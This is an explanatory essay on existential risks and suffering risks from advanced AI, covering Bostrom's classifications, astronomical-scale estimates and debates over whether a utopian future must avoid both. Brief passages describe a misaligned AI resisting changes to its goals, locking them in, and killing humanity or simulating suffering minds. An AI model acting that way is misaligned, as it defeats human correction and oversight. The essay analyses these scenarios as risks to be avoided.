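# The existential risks and suffering risks that a utopian AI future would have to avoid

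## What are existential risks and suffering risks?

An existential risk threatens to end humanity prematurely or to destroy most of its potential for good. A suffering risk threatens to create severe suffering on a scale far beyond anything in Earth's history. Both terms come from a small field that combines moral philosophy and forecasting to study how the long-term future could go very well or very badly. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is a central topic in that field.

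In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), David Althaus and Lukas Gloor argue that much discussion of the long-term future leaves out too much by asking only whether humanity will go extinct or build a flourishing utopia. People could survive without getting anywhere near a utopia. Futures without people could also differ greatly, since an AI that outlived its makers might leave the galaxy almost empty of feeling or fill it with minds in pain. Max Daniel made a similar objection in the Center's talk *S-risks* (2017), where he described a continuum from the worst futures to the best. The Center, formerly the Foundational Research Institute, works mainly on suffering risks, so its staff have a reason to stress them, but a choice between extinction and utopia omits these possibilities however much weight one gives to suffering.

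### Existential risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk". In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted dangers by scope (how many people they affect) and intensity (how badly they affect each person). A stolen car is personal and endurable, a fatal car crash is personal and terminal, genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal. Such an outcome would either annihilate the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

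Permanence is central to this definition. Bostrom classed a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade as an endurable risk, because humanity could eventually recover from it, though he added that endurable does not mean acceptable. Whether something is a risk, in Bostrom's sense, depends on what people have reason to believe when they act. He counted the first atomic test as the first man-made existential risk, because some people at the time worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so, but nobody could be sure beforehand.

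The term caught on slowly. Bloom, Pace and colleagues recount in *Existential risk* that Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, partly to study such dangers. A decade after the first paper, he tightened the definition in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), specifying that the extinction must be premature and that the lost potential must be for *desirable* development. He had earlier described the scope as humankind and its successors, and he now stated more exactly that the harm must reach all, or almost all, future generations. Bostrom calls it an existential success if humanity realizes a good part of its potential and then dies out billions of years from now because the universe has run down.

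The 2013 paper replaced an earlier scheme (bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers) with four classes defined in terms of technological maturity. A civilization is technologically mature when its economic productivity and control over nature are close to the maximum feasible.

- **Human extinction:** humanity dies out before it reaches maturity. A terrorist might, for example, release an engineered virus that spreads unnoticed for a long time and then kills nearly everyone it has infected, and the survivors might not last.
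- **Permanent stagnation:** humanity survives but never reaches maturity. A stable world regime could block further technological change and use surveillance to make its own overthrow impossible.
- **Flawed realization:** humanity reaches maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed", so that it achieves only a small part of the possible value and cannot put the fault right. In Bostrom's example, machines replace biological people and build a rich, capable civilization, but they have no conscious experience, and so nobody is there to enjoy the wealth.
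- **Subsequent ruination:** humanity reaches maturity in good order and loses its prospects later, perhaps to hostile extraterrestrials. Bostrom thinks this class matters little in practice, since people today can affect what happens after maturity only by helping humanity to arrive there in good condition.

A flawed realization can look good at first. Bostrom describes a variant in which a mature civilization starts out excellent but has internal divisions that split it into rival factions, whose wars or economic competition gradually destroy what was good about it.

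An observer could establish human extinction or permanent stagnation without any moral judgment, but identifying flawed realization or subsequent ruination requires a view about what is valuable. Two people could study the same peaceful and wealthy civilization and disagree about whether it had suffered an existential catastrophe. Bostrom accepts this, and even allows that an existential catastrophe could be beneficial on balance if it prevented a worse one.

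The boundaries between the classes can also be awkward to apply to AI. The 2013 paper defines "humanity" as all intelligent life that originates on Earth, so descendants who had changed themselves beyond biological recognition would still count. In an example that Bostrom listed under sudden extinction in the 2002 paper, someone gives a superintelligent machine a mathematical problem, and the machine wipes out *Homo sapiens* by turning all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator. But the machine is itself an intelligence from Earth, so if it went on to develop its own science and culture, the 2013 definition would seem to move the case from extinction to flawed realization. It would be an existential catastrophe under either heading, provided that the machine's future held little of value.

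Philosophers have not settled how to define existential catastrophe. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks among other things whether to define it as a loss of potential or of expected value. The expected value of a gamble is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose that a war destroys civilization and leaves a one-in-a-hundred chance of full recovery. The best future is still attainable, so in a strict sense the potential survives. But the expected value of the future has fallen by about 99 per cent, and most people would want to call that a catastrophe without waiting to see whether civilization recovers.

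Writers on AI often use the term more narrowly. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) documents public figures and researchers using "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" as synonyms, and proposes that existential risk should primarily mean the risk of extinction. Other recent work keeps the broad sense. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines existential risk as a threat to humanity's long-term potential and treats it as a subset of catastrophic risk, a category that several million deaths would be enough to meet. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) gives the two ideas separate names and reserves "AI extinction risk" for the biological end of the species. The narrow usage has an advantage, because people can agree on whether a species has died out without agreeing on what makes a future good. But it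 excludes the permanent world regime and the civilization of unconscious machines, either of which would rule out a utopia as surely as extinction would. The broad sense, which includes extinction risk, is therefore the right one for asking what a utopian future has to avoid.

### Suffering risk

The idea of a suffering risk goes back to Brian Tomasik, an essayist who writes about reducing suffering. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) challenged the assumption that humanity's spread into space would be good, and described several ways the future could contain more suffering without anyone being cruel. Settlers might seed other planets with wild animals, whose lives Tomasik believes contain a great deal of pain. Scientists with vast computing power might simulate evolution in enough detail that the simulated creatures could feel. A large AI system might also rely on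 "suffering subroutines", small internal programs that resemble a brain's pain processes closely enough to suffer.

Althaus and Gloor credit Tomasik with having "essentially coined the term", which they use in the short forms "suffering risk" and "s-risk". In a note to his 2013 paper, Bostrom observes that some states may be much worse than death and that the scale of severity could be extended to include a "hellish" level, but he does not pursue the idea there.

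Two of Tomasik's three scenarios assume that a computer program could feel something. Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, and a digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware, whether copied from a particular human brain or designed from scratch. Whether any digital mind could be sentient is disputed. DiGiovanni notes in *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* that some theories of consciousness allow it, but calls the position philosophically controversial. In *s risk faq*, Tobias Baumann supports it with a thought experiment in which a surgeon replaces the neurons of a living brain one at a time, each with a chip that does exactly the same job. The person goes on talking and behaving as before, and no single replacement seems a plausible point for feeling to stop. The argument cannot exclude a gradual fading, however, and a sceptic may hold that feeling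 depends on the biological material itself. There would be suffering risks even if digital minds could not be sentient, since animals on other planets would be sentient in the ordinary way, but the largest estimates of possible suffering depend on digital sentience.

Two definitions of suffering risk are in use, one comparing the suffering with past suffering and the other with expected future suffering. In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) define it as the risk of an outcome in which severe suffering reaches astronomical proportions and far exceeds all suffering on Earth so far. Althaus and Gloor's essay originally made the same comparison, as the wording Baumann quotes from it shows, but the version last edited in 2019 defines suffering risks as risks of events that cause suffering in "cosmically significant amounts", where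 "significant" means large relative to expected future suffering. Althaus and Gloor restrict this to "action-relevant" suffering, which DiGiovanni explains as suffering over which intelligent life from Earth may have some control.

Whether an outcome counts as a suffering risk can depend on whether it is compared with past suffering on Earth or with expected future suffering. Suppose all the suffering in Earth's history equals one unit, and the suffering that people can still influence is, in expectation, a billion units. Now suppose a flaw in an otherwise happy interstellar civilization condemns a tiny minority of its members to misery, totaling a thousand units. Compared with Earth's history, the flaw is clearly a suffering risk, since it causes a thousand times as much suffering. But that is only a millionth of the expected suffering that people can still influence, so the flaw doesn't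 qualify by the second standard.

Under the historical yardstick, a civilization that nearly everyone would be glad to live in can count as a suffering risk alongside a galaxy of torture chambers, and a careless reader may conclude that someone wants to prevent both. The category can also include events that even a person devoted to reducing suffering would consider a very low priority. The revised yardstick avoids these problems, but it depends on a forecast that nobody can make with confidence, and an event may enter or leave the category whenever the forecast changes.

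In the revised wording, "significant" should be read as comparing the suffering an event would cause with total expected future suffering, not as measuring how much the event would raise that total once it happened. Suppose an event has probability *p* and would cause an amount of suffering *S*, while all other sources contribute *R*. Expected future suffering is then *pS + R*. If the event happens, the total rises by only *(1 − p)S*, because it already included *pS*. Judged by that increase, a nearly certain disaster would not count as significant, which would be absurd. Judged by *S* itself, a disaster that is both nearly certain and larger than everything else counts as significant because it makes up most of the total.

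General overviews have mostly kept to defining suffering risks by comparison to the past. *S-risks*, from the careers organization 80,000 Hours, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) both do this. This definition is the easier of the two to apply, and it is enough for most purposes as long as one remembers that the events it covers may differ in size by many orders of magnitude. It also leaves open whether every suffering risk is an existential risk, which depends on what one counts as part of humanity's potential.

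### Why the numbers are astronomical

The word "astronomical" is close to literal, since the estimates behind it start from the number of stars and how long they last. Bostrom introduces them with a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see the greater difference between peace and the war that leaves survivors. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because extinction also rules out everyone who might have lived afterwards. In the 2013 paper, Bostrom gives three figures for how many people that is, each as a lower bound.

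| Estimate | Population | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ lives | Humans on Earth | Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time |
| 10³⁴ years of life | Biological humans across the reachable universe | One planet per thousand stars supports a billion people for a billion years |
| 10⁵⁴ years of life | Digital minds powered by stars | Each star powers 10⁴² computing operations a second for 5 billion years, and a human brain needs 10¹⁷ |

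The smallest figure, ten thousand trillion lives, can be reproduced by assuming a population of a billion people that lasts a billion years. That makes 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of roughly a century each. Reaching this total would not require space travel or a new kind of mind, but civilization would have to last about a hundred thousand times longer than it has so far.

The largest figure, about 10⁵⁴ years of digital life, starts from a single star. Dividing the star's 10⁴² operations a second by the 10¹⁷ that one brain needs gives 10²⁵ minds running at once. Over 5 billion years they would live through about 5 × 10³⁴ years of experience. The figures for biological humans and for digital minds both imply a few times 10¹⁹ reachable stars, and multiplying by that number gives a total near 10⁵⁴. Bostrom concedes that several of the inputs are debatable but replies that an error of a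 few orders of magnitude would barely change the conclusion. That is a fair reply for the physical inputs, but not for the philosophical assumption that programs can feel. If they cannot, 10⁵⁴ years of digital life contain no experience, and the estimate for biological humans is the largest that remains. All three figures are estimates of how much life the available resources could support, not predictions.

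Numbers of this size dominate any calculation of expected value. Cutting the probability of existential catastrophe by a millionth of one percentage point has an expected value of a hundred million lives (10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸). Bostrom derives a rule of thumb from such calculations, which he calls maxipok, that puts avoiding existential catastrophe first. He states his moral assumptions explicitly. He assumes that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives have twice the value of one, and that a life's value doesn't depend on when it occurs or whether the person already exists. The calculation will be much less persuasive to someone who thinks nothing is lost when people are never born. Bostrom also acknowledges unresolved problems with extremely small probabilities and infinite values.

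The same capacity could support miserable lives. Sotala and Gloor start from the figure of 10²⁵ minds around one star and point out that if even a small fraction of the minds in a populated universe lived in hellish conditions, they would suffer vastly more than all the creatures in Earth's history. If only one in a billion of those 10²⁵ minds were miserable, that would be 10¹⁶ at a time, as many as all the lives in Bostrom's estimate for Earth over the next billion years. The moral assumptions here are less demanding, because many people doubt that failing to create a happy person is a loss, but very few doubt that creating a tormented one is bad.

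### Why AI matters to both

Advanced AI here means systems that match or surpass people across most intellectual work, and a superintelligence would surpass them by a wide margin. Alignment is the task of making such a system pursue what its makers or users intend, and a misaligned AI has goals that differ from those intentions. Leading AI systems in late 2026 can complete programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved mathematical theorems that people had tried and failed to prove for decades. They do not yet outperform the best human experts at everything, and the methods for aligning and monitoring them remain imperfect.

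DiGiovanni gives several reasons why AI could shape the long-term future more than other technologies. People can copy software, so a capable system can multiply in a way that skilled workers cannot. AI also doesn't have the limits of a biological brain. And an AI that pursues a fixed goal has an incentive to keep that goal from changing, because it evaluates any proposed change by its current goal. If such a system also gained enough power to prevent interference, its goals could become locked in, meaning practically impossible for anyone to change.

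Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), focus on the loss of human control over AI because it could lead to human extinction. They argue that an improbable event can deserve as much concern as a probable one if its consequences are bad enough. The same reasoning applies to suffering risks. An AI that controlled the resources of many stars could run digital minds in the numbers that Bostrom calculated, and if its goals took no account of their suffering, it would have no reason of its own to spare them.

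## Where do the two categories overlap, and where do they part?

Some futures would be both existential and suffering catastrophes, and others would be only one of the two. Writers in the field disagree about how to describe the overlap, and the disagreement starts with the grid Bostrom used to locate existential risk.

### Bostrom's grid and its missing level

In the 2002 version of Bostrom's grid, existential risks were those that were both global in scope and terminal in severity. "Terminal" included more than death. For a single person, Bostrom's examples include permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime prison sentence, because either would rule out most of the life that the person hoped for. In the 2013 version, Bostrom added two wider scopes, trans-generational (many generations) and pan-generational (all or almost all future generations), and called the worst severity "crushing".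 An existential risk now had to be both pan-generational and crushing.

Both versions of Bostrom's grid put a quick death and decades of torture in the same severity column. His note on "hellish" severity would separate them, but he placed no outcome at that level. Sotala and Gloor added a "hellish" column to a simplified grid and filled it in for every row.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal | Hellish |
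|---|---|---|---|
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Extinction | Global hellscape |
| Personal | Stolen car | Death | Extended torture followed by death |

For the personal row, they rely partly on surveys of patients. They report that most of the seriously ill hospital patients in one study considered incontinence, dependence on a feeding tube and being unable to get out of bed worse than death. That slightly overstates the result. The team asked 180 patients to rate each condition on a five-point scale, and many rated conditions like these as equal to *or* worse than death, as the study's lead researcher explains in *What Do Hospitalized Patients Say Would Be Worse Than Death?*, a post from CHIBE, a health-economics center at the University of Pennsylvania.

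The researcher also warns against taking the answers literally. Most of the patients did not have the conditions they were rating, and people often adapt to conditions they once thought unbearable. Asking about one impairment at a time may also lead people to give it too much weight. The scale had three grades better than death but only one worse, so it could not show how much worse than death anyone considered a condition.

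Such judgments also shift with circumstances. Kinchin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does context matter?*, surveyed 5,371 adults in Australia, Ireland and the United Kingdom. Respondents repeatedly compared two states of health with immediate death, and the researchers used these choices to estimate a value for each state. Among Australians, 15.5 per cent of the health states were valued as worse than death. This rose to 32.5 per cent of the states when respondents first imagined having a terminal illness, three months to live and little support.

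Voluntary euthanasia, which Sotala and Gloor also cite, is stronger evidence because the people who choose it are judging conditions they live with. It doesn't show how common such states are, but the hellish column requires only that some fates be worse than death for the person concerned. Few would dispute that extended torture with no chance of rescue is one of them.

### From a person to a civilization

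A patient has a single point of view from which to compare living on with dying, but a civilization has no experiences apart from those of its members, some of whom may be happy while others are in agony. Calling its fate worse than extinction therefore requires a view about how to weigh one person's misery against another's happiness, which no survey of patients can supply.

Extinction also differs from the death of an individual because it prevents future people from existing as well as killing those alive. In his talk for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Max Daniel used the example of a chicken in a battery cage, whose life many people think is so bad that it would be better not to bring the bird into existence. This judgment about whether to start a life is more relevant here than one about whether to end it, since most of the victims of an astronomical catastrophe would be beings who do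 not exist yet.

Bostrom acknowledged that his 2002 classification of sudden extinctions assumed that being alive is not worse than not existing. If that assumption were false, he wrote, humanity's voluntary extinction would not count as an existential disaster. He goes a little further in a note to his 2013 paper, suggesting that humanity should ideally acquire the means of collective euthanasia in case long deliberation led it to prefer a quick end, which he thinks fairly unlikely. He adds that this might help only if humanity first became wise enough not to use those means by mistake.

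A civilization in a hellish state might not have that option. If an AI controlled its surroundings completely, it could keep people alive against their will, or create new minds faster than the old ones died. So a civilization's fate could be worse than extinction, as a person's can be worse than death. The harder cases are civilizations in which only some members suffer.

### Three suffering outcomes

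Sotala and Gloor define three outcomes that cover these mixed cases, and note that one future may fit more than one definition.

- **Astronomical suffering outcome:** at some point in time, a fraction of the population is in hellish suffering, and the fraction contains enough people for their suffering to overwhelm all the suffering in Earth's history.
- **Net suffering outcome:** at some point in time, more people have lives filled mostly with suffering than have lives filled mostly with happiness.
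- **Pan-generational net suffering outcome:** mostly unhappy lives outnumber mostly happy ones when one counts everyone who will ever live.

The two "net" outcomes are based on a deliberately simple calculation that counts a predominantly happy life as +1, a predominantly unhappy life as −1 and nonexistence as 0. Suppose 10 billion people live in one era, and 6 billion of them have mostly unhappy lives. The sum for that era is −2 billion, so this is a net suffering outcome. If a trillion people live later and 99 per cent of them are happy, the later sum is +980 billion, and the civilization avoids a pan-generational net suffering outcome. It would not avoid one if 60 per cent of people in every later era also had mostly unhappy lives.

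The calculation ignores intensity, so a population with 49 per cent in agony and 51 per cent mildly content would have a positive sum, although many people would consider it worse than no population at all. The "net" outcomes also have no minimum size. Bostrom describes a small human population living miserably in a wrecked ecosystem, with great technological capabilities that it fails to use. He counts this net suffering outcome as an existential catastrophe if nobody reverses it, but it may involve too few people suffering to meet the usual definition of a suffering risk.

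One of Greaves's candidate definitions can be used to decide which of the three outcomes are existential catastrophes. Under this definition, an existential catastrophe is an event that destroys, in expectation, a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Greaves measures that value by how much would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. She suggests that "large" might mean 90 per cent, though 50 per cent would also be reasonable.

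If we set the expected value of the future at 100, extinction is by definition a loss of 100. A future as bad as the expected one was good has a value of −100, which is a loss of 200. On this scale, hellish severity means a loss of more than 100.

Pan-generational net suffering outcomes meet this standard on the simple +1 and −1 calculation if future people greatly outnumber past ones and the future had been expected to go well. A net suffering outcome meets it only if it is permanent or ruins what comes afterwards. A miserable century followed by a billion good years would be terrible but not an existential catastrophe. Whether an astronomical suffering outcome meets the standard depends on what the rest of the population's lives are like.

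Greaves's measure fails for anyone who thinks premature extinction would not be very bad. If the expected future has zero or negative value, a catastrophe has no positive value to destroy. Greaves accepts that such a person would need a different benchmark, and points out that they would probably still want a category that included permanent totalitarian rule.

### Four combinations

In the wiki article *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, ignoranceprior, Bensinger and eFish sort AI scenarios by whether they involve human extinction and whether they involve immense suffering. All four of their scenarios are existential risks, including one in which a misaligned AI keeps people as "pets", limiting their growth but not causing immense suffering. The table below replaces the extinction criterion with whether a scenario is existential in the broad sense, so it can also include outcomes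 that leave humanity's potential largely intact.

| | Suffering risk | Not a suffering risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Existential risk** | A misaligned AI kills all humans and then simulates vast numbers of suffering alien civilizations | A misaligned AI kills all humans and covers the planets it reaches with machines that feel nothing |
| **Not an existential risk** | A flourishing interstellar civilization depends on a small minority of digital workers who suffer severely | A dictatorship uses AI surveillance to rule the world for ten years and then collapses |

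The AI that simulates alien civilizations is both an existential risk and a suffering risk, because it ends humanity's prospects and creates suffering on an astronomical scale. Keeping a few humans alive would do little to change this, since an AI that filled the universe with suffering would still have destroyed almost everything of value that humanity could have achieved.

The AI that builds unfeeling machines would cause an existential catastrophe without a suffering catastrophe. People might suffer while it killed them, but not on an astronomical scale, and nobody would be left to suffer afterwards. The scenario with human pets is another example, because the pets might even be comfortable but could never develop any further.

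An interstellar civilization could achieve most of what humanity is capable of while a small minority of its population, its workers, suffers. This would not be an existential catastrophe, since humanity's potential survives. It would still count as a suffering risk because even a small minority of an interstellar population can be enormous.

The ten-year dictatorship fits neither category, for the same reason that Bostrom classed a Nazi-style empire of that length as endurable. It would be horrific for the people living under it and would kill many of them. If AI made the regime permanent, it would become an existential risk. If the regime also spread to thousands of planets and kept their inhabitants in misery, it would be a suffering risk as well.

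Two of these placements assume that digital minds can feel. If they cannot, neither the simulated aliens nor the digital workers suffer. The AI that runs the simulated aliens is then only an existential risk, and the digital workers' civilization no longer belongs in the table's left-hand column.

### One unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones

In an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Althaus and Gloor imagine an event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already contains 10³⁵ happy individuals. They call this a suffering risk but not an existential risk.

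With 10²⁵ unhappy beings and 10³⁵ happy ones, there would be one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones. On Earth today, with about eight billion people, that proportion would come to less than one person. Yet only about a hundred billion (10¹¹) humans have ever been born, so the event would create a hundred trillion (10¹⁴) unhappy beings for each of them. This comparison somewhat overstates the event's size relative to Earth's past suffering, because it leaves out animals, which have far outnumbered humans.

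How much value the event destroys depends on what Althaus and Gloor call a normative exchange rate, meaning how much happiness it takes to counterbalance a given amount of suffering. Let *w* be the number of happy lives needed to balance one unhappy life. The event then destroys the following fraction of the future's value:

*w* × 10²⁵ ÷ 10³⁵ = *w* × 10⁻¹⁰

If one happy life balances one unhappy life, the loss is a ten-billionth. For the loss to reach 90 per cent, *w*, the number of happy lives needed to balance one unhappy life, would have to be nine billion. People who believe that no amount of happiness can make up for torture reject any finite value of *w*, so they could consistently call the event an existential catastrophe if the unhappy beings were in torment. Almost everyone else would have to agree with Althaus and Gloor that it is not one.

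They allow that the event does waste potential in a weak sense, because the future would have been slightly better still if the unhappy beings had been happy. At a one-to-one exchange rate between happiness and suffering, counting this missed happiness doubles the loss to two ten-billionths. But existential risk requires a drastic loss. If any shortfall from perfection counted, every future that people could realistically hope for would be an existential catastrophe.

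The example resembles Ursula Le Guin's story *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas*, in which a happy city depends on the misery of a single child. Readers who would leave Omelas can object to the child's treatment without believing that the city has wasted its potential or calculating how happy everyone else is.

### Is a suffering risk a kind of existential risk?

Writers for the same organization have disagreed about how the two categories relate. Althaus and Gloor objected that Bostrom's definition "lumps together" vast suffering and extinction, and wanted to separate suffering risks from risks of "mere" extinction or failed potential. In a talk a year later, Daniel described suffering risks as a subclass of existential risks and called them "the worst existential risks". He argued that extinction removes everything valuable from the future of humanity and its successors, whereas a suffering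 risk threatens sentient life throughout the universe and adds things that are bad in themselves.

Daniel used "worst" to refer only to scope and severity. Daniel denied that preventing the worst risks must be the best thing to do, since that also depends on how likely the risks are, how much anyone can do about them and how many people are already working on them.

In a passage revised in June 2019, Daniel concedes that some suffering risks may not be existential risks. The example is a universe that is one quarter suffering and three quarters happiness, which some people might regard as humanity fulfilling its potential. Whether this universe counts as an existential catastrophe depends on how much happiness it takes to offset the suffering. Suppose the suffering is as intense as the happiness. If each unit of suffering cancels one unit of happiness, the universe is worth half as much as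 a completely happy one (¾ − ¼ = ½). If each unit of suffering cancels three, the universe is worth nothing (¾ − 3 × ¼ = 0), no better than extinction.

The concession is right, so the claim that every suffering risk is an existential risk is false. The word "scope" causes some of the confusion. On Bostrom's grid, scope depends on who is affected, ranging from one person, through a distinct group, to everyone in all generations. Whether something is a suffering risk depends on the total amount of suffering. The 10²⁵ unhappy beings in Althaus and Gloor's example are a tiny fraction of their civilization, so their misery has local scope on the grid, even though it may exceed all the suffering in Earth's history.

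In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) uses the term "hyperexistential risk" for any outcome of advanced AI that is worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips, a standard example of something worthless. ignoranceprior and colleagues think it is unclear whether every hyperexistential risk is a suffering risk. They suggest that every suffering risk is arguably hyperexistential, though, because a universe filled with severe suffering would probably be worse than death.

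That reason covers only the most extreme suffering risks. A universe with ten billion happy beings for every unhappy one could still contain astronomical suffering, but hardly anyone would prefer a universe of paperclips. An outcome can also be worse than extinction without involving suffering on an astronomical scale. If an AI tortured everyone now alive for a year and then killed them, that would be worse than killing them at once, but the total suffering would probably be less than all the suffering in Earth's history. The term "hyperexistential" is useful for outcomes worse than extinction, but it leaves out astronomical suffering in a future that is good overall.

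Both main names can also mislead. "Existential" suggests that humanity's survival is at stake. Greaves has some sympathy with the complaint that the word fits poorly when people survive, though she offers the reply that the existence of a flourishing future is at stake. Even specialists have used the word in its narrow sense. Althaus and Gloor point out that in 2016 the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk described its subject as "human extinction-level risks".

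"Suffering risk" has the opposite fault, because the term doesn't indicate an astronomical scale. Factory farming makes billions of animals suffer, and a newcomer might call its spread a suffering risk. By the usual definition, it would be one only if the suffering came to exceed all the suffering in Earth's history. "Doom", a common word in arguments about AI, is vaguer than either term. *Varieties of Doom* objects that people use it for a range of AI outcomes, some less bad than death and some worse, and so appear to agree more than they do.

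Treating suffering risks as a subclass of existential risks could lead someone to conclude that a civilization that had avoided every existential catastrophe had no serious suffering left to prevent. Keeping the categories entirely separate obscures what they share, since a universe of torment would ruin humanity's potential as thoroughly as extinction would. Treating them as overlapping avoids both mistakes, but calling something a suffering risk then leaves open whether the future as a whole would be good or bad.

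## Why does a utopian future depend on avoiding both, and would that be enough?

A utopian future is a lasting one that achieves most of the good that was feasible. This definition doesn't specify what the good consists of, and writers have described such a future in very different ways. In all of their descriptions, humanity has already got past the greatest dangers.

### Three pictures of a very good future

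The picture closest to the present is *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. It describes the first five to ten years after the arrival of "powerful AI", meaning systems that are smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and run in millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. Amodei doesn't expect an overnight transformation, because experiments on cells and patients take time however clever the experimenter is, and people are slow to change their laws and habits. But he thinks that if everything goes right, a decade could be enough to defeat most diseases, lift billions of people out of poverty and revive liberal democracy. He is less sure how people would support themselves once AI could do every job better and more cheaply, and suspects that nobody has yet imagined the answer well.

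Amodei's description of a future in which "everything goes right" assumes that the AI is aligned. With unaligned AI, he remarks, "we're back to talking about risks". His five areas (physical health, mental health, poverty, government, and work and meaning) all concern human life. He also avoids uploaded minds and space exploration, because he thinks they make such discussions sound like science fiction. His picture of success therefore leaves out the settings in which suffering could become astronomical.

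Amodei's later essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) covers the dangers on the way: AI that turns against people, terrorists and dictators who misuse it, economic upheaval, and the side effects of very rapid change. He thought humanity's odds were good and that "stopping or even substantially slowing" AI was untenable. By September his position had shifted. *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak* (Olson, 2026) discusses a new essay in which Amodei proposed that AI companies slow their most advanced research because of signs that the technology might escape control.

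In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom supposes that the transition to superintelligence has gone well, technology is mature and society is well governed. In this "solved world", no practical problems need human effort. Machines would do every job, and they might also be better at things people now do outside work, such as bringing up children. Bostrom asks what could still make life worth living. His answers include pleasure, rich experience, activities that people pursue for their own sake, and purposes that they invent or take from their traditions and from one another.

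The third picture is the "common-sense utopia" that Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill describe in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. A hundred billion people, all wonderfully happy, live on Earth or beyond it as they choose. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and "non-biological beings" suffer very little. That last condition assumes that suffering risks have been avoided. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe this future to ask whether it would be as good as it looks, not to endorse it as an ideal.

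### The dependence argument

These pictures describe what their authors hope for, but they don't explain why a utopia has to avoid both kinds of catastrophe. An argument for that needs six steps.

1. A utopian future is a lasting one that achieves most of the good that was feasible.
2. An existential catastrophe permanently prevents humanity from achieving most of that good.
3. So an existential catastrophe rules out a utopian future.
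4. A suffering catastrophe creates severe suffering on a scale far beyond anything in Earth's history.
5. No future that contains so much severe suffering is utopian, however much happiness it also contains.
6. So a suffering catastrophe rules out a utopian future.

A utopian future depends on avoiding existential catastrophe almost by definition, because the loss is permanent. The only way to reject this is to deny that extinction loses anything good. Someone who believes that only suffering matters could deny it, because an empty universe contains no suffering and so would be as good as any future could be.

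The argument about suffering needs the moral premise in step 5. Without it, a future could achieve nearly all the feasible good and still contain astronomical suffering. Althaus and Gloor imagine a future with one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones. If one being's suffering cancels out one being's happiness, that future loses only a ten-billionth of its value, so it is a utopia by the definition in step 1.

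Giving suffering somewhat more weight than happiness doesn't change this. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, estimates that bad things such as suffering deserve about four to ten times as much weight as good things such as happiness. Even at ten times the weight, the loss in Althaus and Gloor's example is only a billionth. A future in which a tenth or a half of the population suffered would lose a great deal of value at these weights, so we wouldn't need a special premise to disqualify it. Step 5 matters for futures in which many people suffer but they are a tiny minority of the population.

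### The child in Omelas

Le Guin's story (1973) is a useful test of the moral premise because it reduces the minority to one. Omelas is a joyful city with no king and no slaves. A child sits in a locked room under one of its buildings, hungry, filthy and frightened. Everyone in the city knows about the child, and knows that if anyone cleaned, fed or comforted the child, the happiness of Omelas would end that day. Most citizens are horrified when they first learn of this, and then come to accept it. A few walk out of the city alone and never come back.

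Readers who admire the few who leave Omelas may think that the city is not a utopia, that the world would be better without it, or that it is wrong to benefit from the child's suffering. The people who leave act only on the last of these judgments, since they don't free the child or try to bring the city down. The moral premise requires the first judgment, that the city's happiness doesn't make it a utopia, and a reader can agree with that without thinking that Omelas should never have existed.

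Someone who accepts the trade can reasonably reply that refusing it has victims too, since thousands of people would lose their happiness in exchange for a small improvement in one life. The citizens of Omelas reason this way, and add that the child may by now be too damaged to enjoy freedom. Real societies also accept some terrible harms in exchange for general benefits. They build roads knowing that some people will die on them, and hardly anyone proposes to abolish cars. If one ruined life disqualifies a society from being a utopia, no large society will ever be one.

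The comparison with roads is weaker than it looks, because drivers share both the risk and the benefit, and nobody needs the crashes to happen. In Omelas, the child gets nothing, and the city depends on the child's continued misery. A civilization that ran on the labor of suffering digital minds would be more like Omelas, because those minds would suffer while others benefited.

The story also stipulates that the suffering is necessary, but in a real advanced civilization it probably would not be. A society that could build digital workers could presumably look for ways to build them without pain, or without any feelings at all. This suggests a more modest premise, that no future is utopian if it tolerates astronomical suffering that it could prevent with little sacrifice. Even a person who would stay in Omelas can accept this, since the only reason to stay is that the happiness has no other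 source. This premise is enough to explain why anyone aiming at a utopia should try to avoid suffering risks. It does not settle what to think about suffering that everyone else's happiness really did depend on.

### Surviving and flourishing

MacAskill thinks that even if humanity avoids both kinds of catastrophe, it might end up with only a small part of what it could have had. Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) distinguishes two ways of improving the future. One is to raise the chance of "surviving", or avoiding catastrophes such as extinction or permanent disempowerment that would leave the future with roughly no value. The other is to improve "flourishing", the quality of the future if people do survive.

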